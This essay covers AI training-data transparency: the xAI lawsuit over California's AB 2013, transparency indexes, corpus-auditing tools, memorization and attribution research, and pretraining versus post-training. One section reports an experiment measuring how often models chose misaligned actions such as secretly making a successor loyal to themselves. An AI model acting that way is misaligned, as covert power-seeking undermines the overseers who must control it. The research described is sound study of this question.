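Elon Musk's company xAI has made the trade-secrets objection in court. It is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's argument that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models. California's lawyers reply that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

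The objection is stronger for some facts than for others. Marin needed over 1,000 experiments to choose its mixture, so a company that had paid for similar work would lose something by publishing the exact proportions. A rival would seem to gain less from learning that a corpus contains no Uyghur.

Lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic settled the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. In a case against Meta, a federal judge held that training on authors' books without their consent was fair use. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the 13 authors asked to appeal because courts had ruled differently on the question. While the law is unsettled, a company that writes "shadow library" in the provenance column may be supplying evidence against itself. This explains why developers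 won't volunteer the information, but it's a poor argument against requiring it, because the writers concerned have no other easy way to find out whether their work was used.

Misuse is mostly a danger of releasing a corpus or making it searchable. Elazar and colleagues estimated that one large web corpus, mC4-en, contained about 200 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. Publishing the text with a good search tool might expose people, though the totals alone do not. Detailed labels can also be misused. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), including *Provocations* co-author Maria Antoniak, labeled passages by their storytelling qualities. They warn that someone could use the labels to find intimate personal disclosures or to assemble training text full of manipulative stories.

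### Corpora too large to read

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, but programs can find the parts worth reading. In an early demonstration, *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar and colleagues built tools to count and search text at scale and applied them to ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile.

One of their methods was to count how many documents had each length. In an ordinary collection, the counts should change smoothly with length, so a sudden spike suggests something artificial. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long. They came from a set of mathematics problems that someone had cut off at that length. In C4, which has no exact duplicates, spikes led the researchers to large groups of pages made from the same template, including pages from a phone-lookup site that each listed a different number.

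They also found that about half the documents in another corpus, RedPajama, were duplicates, and that several corpora contained questions from popular tests of language models. While this work was still going on, the builders of Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, used the findings to improve it and discovered bugs in their first attempt at deduplication.

Johnson and colleagues later studied how far passages in Dolma had the qualities of a story, such as conflict, sensory detail, or events seen through a character's eyes. These qualities are much harder to count. People first rated about 400 passages by hand, which took several months to calibrate. The researchers then had a large language model rate 25,000 passages and used its ratings to train smaller programs, which labeled about 13 million. The programs' labels matched the human ratings nearly as well as the human readers' ratings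 matched one another.

Johnson and colleagues found that passages from Reddit and from the old books of Project Gutenberg tended to present a character's point of view, while Wikipedia did more to place events in time. But passages from a single source varied, on average, almost as much as passages from the whole collection. On a scale where 1 means equal variety, the average source scored 0.96 and Reddit scored 1.09. A developer who disclosed only that a corpus was 10% Reddit would therefore tell readers little about the kinds of stories in it. Johnson and colleagues have not shown that these differences affect what a model writes.

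Marin shows that builders can check an entire corpus as large as recent ones. The team started with 18.7 billion documents containing 25.25 trillion tokens. It removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 13.66 billion from documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. The code is public, so anyone can read these rules. The catalog has much less of the history that Klein and colleagues want, and for most of the text, Marin depends on what the original compilers recorded.

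These projects don't replace reading, but the size of a corpus is no excuse for publishing nothing about it. Marin's builders catalog their data as a routine part of preparing it, and a commercial developer must also know where its files came from to use them.

### What developers disclose now

Companies have recently become less forthcoming. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers out of 100 on what they reveal, and 20 of its current 100 indicators concern data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and from the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies already in the index also fell, Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal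 and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may face different pressures. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, notes that companies still tend to score poorly on disclosing the sources and contents of their data.

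The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this requirement to new models from August 2025 and gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the summary, in which providers list the main datasets and the web domains from which they scraped the most text.

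California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. Popular AI lists the 12 topics that developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also state whether they cleaned the data and why, which comes close to the reasons that Klein and colleagues find missing. But the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works or define how detailed a summary must be. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. An illustrator could not tell from a list like that whether a model had trained on a particular drawing.

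In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI's case continues, and xAI appealed. In July, groups of AI researchers urged the appeals court to uphold the law, arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). The court heard arguments on November 18. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

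## How far training data explains what a model does

A record of a training corpus is most useful if the texts help explain how the model behaves. Since 2023, Mimno and his students have published evidence for and against that connection, starting with a study of poetry.

### Poems that ChatGPT could recite

D'Souza and Mimno tested memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a training text nearly word for word. They asked four language models for 240 poems by 60 poets who published in the United States, from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first. For each answer they computed the edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the real poem. They counted a poem as memorized if this distance was at most 30% of the poem's length. They chose this generous cutoff after checking the answers by hand, because editions of a poem often differ in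 punctuation and wording.

The most successful prompt gave the poem's first line and the poet's name. With it, ChatGPT reproduced 72 poems, Google's PaLM reproduced 10, and two smaller models, Pythia and GPT-2, reproduced none. With the first line alone, ChatGPT reproduced 26. PaLM answered "I, too, sing America" with an invented poem about amber waves of grain, but produced the real one when the prompt also named Langston Hughes. So a model may have memorized a poem even if a particular prompt doesn't produce it. D'Souza and Mimno also point out that the smaller models may have trained on poems they can't reproduce.

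Among the facts tested about each poet, the best predictor of memorization was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of the *Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard classroom collection. The length of the poet's Wikipedia page was a weaker predictor, and race and gender had no significant effect.

This is indirect evidence about ChatGPT's training text, because OpenAI had not published it and the researchers had to infer it from what the model could reproduce. The anthology itself may have been in the corpus, or teachers and readers may have copied the work of anthologized poets onto so many websites that it appeared repeatedly in the corpus. The 1983 date probably matters little, since the other editions tested shared 85% to 95% of the relevant content with that one.

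In Cornell's press release, which Neuroscience News published as *AI Chatbots “Memorize” Copyrighted Poems, Raising Ethical Concerns*, D'Souza said of such models, "We don't know what they're trained on." Mimno commented on the choice of poems, saying that they are short and that many are under copyright but widely available from reputable sources.

ChatGPT's answers also changed during the study. In February 2023 it invented poems when it could not recite the ones requested, but by July it often said it didn't know them. One day in July, it refused to provide Sylvia Plath's "Daddy" because of copyright, then provided it when asked again. A count of recited poems therefore depends on whether the model refuses as well as on what it has memorized.

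### Shakespeare and his co-authors

Pretraining can also distort research on other subjects. Hicke and Mimno (2023), in *T5 meets Tybalt*, trained the language model T5 to identify which of 23 authors wrote speeches from English plays of the 1500s and 1600s. The test passages averaged 28 words. On plays held back from this training, the largest version of T5 was right 33% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It did better on these short passages than any other method they tried.

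Hicke and Mimno's T5 model did badly on eight plays that Shakespeare wrote with other people, assigning him more than half of the passages from each play and his co-authors very few. An older method, which compares word frequencies and involves no pretraining, never assigned him more than a quarter of any play's passages. Hicke and Mimno suspect that T5 had already seen these plays in pretraining under Shakespeare's name alone. They treated its pretraining text as unknown, although T5's developers trained it mainly on C4, a public corpus that someone could search for the plays. They advised against using language models to establish authorship in legal or forensic work.

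### When similar text doesn't help

Many researchers assume that a model does better on tasks whose text resembles its pretraining corpus, which is known as the similarity hypothesis. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested it with models trained on C4 and the Pile.

They measured similarity in several ways. One measure compared how often each word or pair of words occurred in the task and in the corpus. Others compared embeddings of whole texts instead of single words. They also used perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly.

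The hypothesis held when the researchers kept the task the same and changed the language. The task was to classify posts as coming from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Pythia, which was trained on the mostly English Pile, did better on the English posts than on translations into six other languages. When the researchers translated only part of each post, performance tended to fall as the translated share grew.

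The hypothesis failed on BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tasks that includes logic puzzles and guessing films from emoji. The researchers computed 30 correlations between similarity and performance, and none was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. With fewer than 20 tasks, though, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. One correlation, for Flan-T5, was −0.67, in the predicted direction, and would have been significant without the correction.

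A comparison of individual questions is more convincing, because it doesn't mix easy tasks with hard ones. For each question, the researchers found the most similar document in the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus. The questions Pythia answered correctly were not consistently closer to a document than those it got wrong. They found the same with GLUE, an older set of language tests, even after finetuning a model on the tasks.

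Another experiment helps explain why. The researchers gave the model the same kind of forum posts and asked whether each was posted before or after noon. The text was about as similar to the Pile as before, but the model did no better than chance. The wording of a post about bicycle brakes usually contains no clue to the time of day, even if the model was trained on many posts about brakes.

Yauney and colleagues say that they have not disproved the hypothesis. All the tasks may have been similar enough to the corpora for the differences not to matter, larger models might behave differently, and a better measure of similarity might work. The measures they used didn't correlate significantly with one another. They also cite earlier findings that models do better on questions about people and numbers that appear often in the corpus. Their result is therefore a reason not to explain a model's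 score by saying that the test "looks like" its training data. They recommend training data attribution for finding out which documents mattered.

### Tracing an output to its sources

The simplest approach is to search the corpus for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's open OLMo models. It sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can find any phrase without reading the whole corpus. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. For each answer, the tool finds the longest phrases that also appear in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to 10 documents for each. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open web pages in the training data that contain the same words.

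A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, since the model might have written the same sentence without it, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that it did. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code made OLMoTrace much worse than a rival method at finding the source of longer passages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are probably much shorter, which would explain some of the difference, but the matches still explain little about why the model chose one answer over another.

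Influence functions come closer to cause and effect. They estimate how a model's prediction of a text $q$ would change if the model had trained without a document $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a text, and $\nabla L$ lists how much $L$ would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The score is high when parameter changes that improve the model's prediction of $z$ also improve its prediction of $q$. The matrix $H$ corrects for interactions between parameters. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, or more than two quintillion for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

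Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such approximations by retraining. They removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or supporting a particular fact, trained small models with and without them, and kept the cases that only the model trained with them had learned. A good method should rank the removed sentences near the top. For patterns like "there are few cars," up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For choosing "himself" over "herself" after "the boy," the best figure was 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, no method exceeded 35%.

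The low figure for facts may not be due entirely to flaws in the methods. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Repeated training on text about Paris could make "Paris" a likelier answer to any question about capitals. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on these facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models must have reached most of their correct answers in other ways. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research in which the gap between influential passages and those that state the fact was smaller in larger models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that other comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether influence methods beat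 keyword search.

Even a sound estimate may not tell a developer what to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic output to its training data. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores partly reflected common words and odd symbols in harmless documents. After correcting for these, the researchers suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training and cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The harmful influence was concentrated in short passages, which a list of documents would not have shown.

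### Pretraining or post-training

ChatGPT's changing answers about "Daddy" suggest that post-training, which uses example conversations and human judgments of which answers are better, may determine more of what users see than the original corpus does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds that "pretraining is a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model," where alignment means how far the model acts as its developers intend. According to the abstract of a 2026 MLSys conference talk, *Rethinking Pretraining*, nearly all of a model's advanced abilities come from pretraining data, but later training is essential for controlling its behavior.

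Klein and colleagues, including Mimno, reply that developers who pay attention to pretraining data can avoid "a perpetual cycle of after-the-fact fixes." They count guardrails, content moderation and training on human feedback among these fixes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument for studying how behavior emerges during training instead of only analyzing finished models. Neither paper reports an experiment comparing better pretraining data with better post-training.

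Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to such a test. They asked whether training on so much text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power makes models behave worse. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model itself.

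The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. The researchers based these documents on the test scenarios, which could have inflated the effect, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios they had written no documents for. Adding stories of misbehaving AI had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of scenarios and leaving the second unchanged.

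All the models then got the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on the good examples chose it 9% of the time. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't erase everything a model learns from the corpus. But the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier to correct, much as *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found for toxic text. If so, nobody could predict the finished model's behavior from the corpus alone.

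When the good examples were added only in the final 1% of training before post-training, the finished model had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating all of pretraining.

The experiment probably understates what post-training can do, because its safety examples dealt mostly with users' harmful requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that this research had not covered the largest models, the training that teaches models to reason, or realistic settings in which a model acts on its own.

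Two other studies support the idea that earlier training has a lasting influence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits in OLMo 3. Patterns taken from early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken the same traits in the finished model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models, which score answers during post-training, carry over values from the language models they start from. But its controlled training runs began with versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been through some post-training, so those runs can't show how much came from the original corpus.

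### The lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) offer contrary evidence in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They asked four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute to write a story, using five slightly different wordings, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias," "Elara," "clockmaker" and "lighthouse," appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and half had a lighthouse.

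If models simply reproduced the patterns in their training text, these words would be common in it. Hamilton and Mimno counted them in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is open. The table gives some of the rates per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
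|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The two names are much more common in the post-training fiction than in the novels or the pretraining data, so post-training is the more likely source. But even in that fiction, "Elias" is 46 times rarer than in the models' own stories, and "lighthouse" is about 300 times rarer. Only about 3,000 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contain any of the 11 words. Those stories make up 3.0% of the stories in the example conversations, 8.0% in the data that compares better and worse answers, and 10.9% in the final stage, in which the model's attempts are scored. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models were probably trained on similar comparison data, which could explain why models from four organizations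 produce the same story.

They used a topic model, Mimno's old tool, to see what the other post-training stories were about, and then read some of them. They found a lot of fan fiction about cartoons and video games, along with crude humor and adult content. They speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual material, leaving the lighthouse keeper as one of the safest choices. They did not test this, but a direct test would be to repeat OLMo 3's post-training without the 3,000 stories and see whether Elias disappears. That would probably take far less compute than repeating pretraining. The earlier OLMo 2 used 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data, compared with about 4.6 trillion for pretraining.
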